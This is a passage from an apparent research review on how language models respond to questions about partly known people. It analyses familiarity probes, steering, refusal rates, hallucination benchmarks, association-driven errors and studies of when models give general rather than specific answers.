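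The famous athletes Gemma-4-12B declined to answer questions about without steering also had lower familiarity scores (AUROC 0.91 to 0.96), as expected if the model declines when familiarity falls below a cut-off. But there were very few of these athletes. Brzezinka's text mentions seven, while a refusal rate of 24% implies ten, perhaps because the two figures come from different runs.

Brzezinka also calls the relationship graded because familiarity and refusal have a rank correlation of about −0.55. But familiarity separates the 7 declined athletes from the 35 answered ones with an AUROC of 0.955, and that two-group split alone would give a correlation of about −0.59. The correlation therefore adds no evidence that the signal is graded.

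The steering results can't settle that question either, because steering creates intermediate hidden states that may never occur naturally. Even if the natural signal had only two values, a small push would move the hidden state to a point between them, and later layers would still respond. A dose-response curve shows how the model reacts to such intermediate values, but researchers need unsteered scores to find out whether they occur for partly known people.

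Finding the smallest dose that changes the model's response to each athlete could combine the two kinds of evidence. If a cut-off acts on a graded signal, this dose should correlate closely with the athlete's unsteered familiarity score, even among famous athletes. If the signal is a switch, differences in score within the famous group are mostly noise and should predict the dose poorly. Brzezinka doesn't report this comparison.

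Familiarity is also probably not the only thing that determines refusals. Without steering, the model declined to answer about 34 of the 42 obscure real athletes but only 27 of the 42 invented ones, who would presumably be the least familiar. The difference could be chance, since the groups are small, or the model may again have treated the invented names as familiar because they resemble famous ones.

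Brzezinka found a second direction at layer 44 by comparing unfamiliar athletes the model declined to answer about with those it did answer about. This direction overlaps only slightly with the familiarity direction. Steering against it reduced refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, while steering towards it had no effect on responses about famous ones. This suggests that a later stage influences refusals separately, so a single familiarity cut-off is too simple to explain them.

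### The same kind of signal with different policies

Whether a model declines at all depends heavily on its training. In Brzezinka's second study, Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B each gave 1,600 answers without declining once, even though probes could separate real from invented names in all three and Bielik-11B had the most graded familiarity scores of any model in the study.

Gemma-4-12B, whose scores hardly changed with popularity, declined in 533 of 1,200 answers about real entities (44%) and 246 of 400 about invented ones (62%). Brzezinka detected refusals with a list of Polish phrases, which could miss unusually worded ones. When Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled the answers about real entities, it found 542 refusals by Gemma-4-12B and apparently one by the other three models combined.

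Gemma-4-12B also declined much more often when asked about real people than about real cities. It declined in 58% of its answers about athletes, 64% about writers and 52% about musicians, but only 3% about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a special caution about biographies. The model probably has a familiarity signal for cities too, because Brzezinka's probe separated its representations of real and invented names on a dataset that includes cities. It might therefore decline to describe a goalkeeper but confidently describe the village where the goalkeeper grew up, even if it had equally little information about both.

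Current commercial models also differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in areas such as business, law and health. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. In late October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort.

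A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the October leaderboard, with 68% of answers correct. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it answered wrongly out of all those it didn't answer correctly, was therefore roughly two thirds. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered only about 59% correctly but got only about 5% wrong.

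Developers can also change how often a model guesses without changing its knowledge much. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy increased only modestly. None of these rates is specific to people. If other models share Gemma-4-12B's caution about biographies, they may guess much less often about people than about other subjects.

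### Wrong answers built from real associations

A model can also make mistakes about partly known people by relying on an association it learned in training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives the example of a model naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two often appear together in text. Asked where the goalkeeper was born, a model might similarly name the city of the club that appears in every match report.

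To find such errors, the study asked LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual questions, then blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. It classed a wrong answer as *associated* with the subject if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. There were 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

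| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

Associated errors are rare for obscure subjects, because the model has few associations with them, but they make up more than a quarter of the errors about popular subjects. They are also much harder to detect. This table shows the AUROC of several signals at separating each kind of error from correct answers in the same model.

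| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on the hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A probe on the model's activations at a person's name can detect when the model is guessing about someone it doesn't know, but it is poor at detecting when the model retrieves the wrong association for someone it does know. The model's internal activity is much the same when it wrongly retrieves "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace as when it correctly retrieves "Chicago" as a place he has lived.

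Training the model to decline had the same problem. The study fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. That is no better than the 29.5% it declined among questions it had originally answered correctly. When the model was trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the questions that had produced them.

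The dividing line between the two kinds of error is somewhat arbitrary. The study set it at the average for correct answers, so associated errors depend on the name at least as much as a typical correct answer does. This choice explains some of their resemblance to correct answers, although changing the hidden states at the name also affected both in similar ways. Errors that depend moderately on the name count as unassociated, along with pure guesses. Many errors about partly known people may be of this moderate kind, and reporting the size of the change as a continuous measure would show how many.

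### Specific answers where a general one would be true

People who are unsure of a detail often give a less precise answer that they know is true. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (August 2026), Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco tested whether language models do this too. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation requires and assert only what they have grounds to believe. When speakers can't do both, they can retreat from a specific description to a general one. Someone who half remembers the cyclist Allan Peiper might call him an Australian, a cyclist or just a person.

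The researchers used about 4,500 facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, covering eight relations such as a person's birthplace and a company's headquarters. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, like "Allan Peiper was born in", with one of three amounts of background information. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote ten general endings for each sentence, such as "his hometown" or "a region in his country" in place of "Victoria". It also invented names that resembled the real ones, so Peiper's replacements sounded Australian.

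The researchers tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. These models were trained only on The Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers could check how often a name occurred in the training data. They sampled 1,000 names for each relation, half real and half invented. Depending on the relation, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name between zero and two times. The invented names were therefore almost absent from the training text, although the researchers did not check every one.

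A linear probe on the last token of the name separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. The probe worked best on layers just before the middle of the model. It did worst on people's places of birth and death, possibly because the invented names for that group occurred most often in The Pile. Srinivas and colleagues don't report how well spelling alone would separate the names, and names written by a language model may have a recognisable style.

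A second probe used the hidden state just before the ending to predict whether the model would write something specific or general. It was no better than chance in early layers but became accurate in later ones, and was more accurate there in the 12-billion-parameter model than in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. The researchers labeled the endings with DeepSeek-R1 32B, which agreed with human labels 87% of the time for specificity and 94% for truthfulness.

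The models overwhelmingly wrote specific endings for both real and invented names. These were often correct for real people, but any specific birthplace is false for an invented person, so the models mostly wrote falsehoods about invented people.

A model might start a specific answer by accident and then be stuck with it, so the researchers also compared endings they had written themselves. They measured each ending's average *surprisal*, which is lower when the model finds the text more likely. For an ending with *n* tokens, it is

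−(1/*n*) × the sum of log p for each token

where p is the probability that the model gives the token. Larger models found incorrect specific endings more likely than true general ones, and adding background information strengthened this preference. Smaller models preferred the general endings.

Averaging over tokens tends to favour longer phrases, because their later words are often easy to predict. Suppose "Victoria" is one token with a probability of 0.02, which gives a surprisal of 3.9. If the five words of "a region in his country" have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, their average surprisal is only 2.5, although the whole phrase has a probability of 3 in a million. This bias could explain some of the smaller models' preference for general endings. It also makes the larger models' preference for specific endings more convincing, because they showed it despite the bias.

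Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the models have the information needed to retreat to a more general answer but don't use it. Such a retreat may be too much to expect of these models, which had no chat training. They predict how text continues, and an article that begins "Allan Peiper was born in" almost always continues with a place name. Repeating the test on chat models would show whether training them to be truthful makes general answers more common.

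The study's data are also unusually well suited to examining partly known people, because many of the names that occur a few hundred times in the training text probably belong to such people. The published analysis groups all real names together, but plotting each real name's probe score and share of specific endings against its count in The Pile would test how familiarity and behaviour change with exposure.

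### Why a general answer can be the best one

For someone like the goalkeeper, a full answer presents a guess as if it were knowledge, and a refusal withholds facts that the model has. A small example with invented numbers shows how a general answer can do better than either.

Suppose naming the correct town scores 1 point, the correct region 0.6 and the correct country 0.3. A wrong answer at any level loses 1 point, and declining to answer scores 0. If the model has a 95% chance of naming the goalkeeper's country correctly, its expected score for doing so is 0.95 × 0.3 − 0.05, or about 0.24. The table gives the chance of being right and the resulting expected score for three players.

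| Answer | Star | Goalkeeper | Amateur player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 95%, score 0.90 | 30%, score −0.40 | 2%, score −0.96 |
| Region | 97%, score 0.55 | 60%, score −0.04 | 10%, score −0.84 |
| Country | 99%, score 0.29 | 95%, score 0.24 | 50%, score −0.35 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model should name the star's town and the goalkeeper's country, and decline to answer about the amateur. A cut-off that makes the model either answer fully or decline rules out the best answer about the goalkeeper. If the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.2 points, the model should name the goalkeeper's region instead, so the right level of detail also depends on how much harm an error would do.

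A general answer is useful only if it contains some information. A model that always answered questions about a person's birthplace with "his hometown" might as well decline. The model could also give the parts it knows, such as a goalkeeper's club and country, and say that it isn't sure which town he was born in.

A familiarity score could help a model choose when to be cautious. For example, models expressed uncertainty more often about subjects with lower KEEN scores. But a single score per person can't tell a model whether to name the town or only the country, because that choice requires an estimate for each possible answer. Scoring rules would also have to reward correct but less specific answers. Artificial Analysis counts partial answers as neither hallucinations nor correct, so naming the right country adds no more to a model's accuracy than declining to answer.
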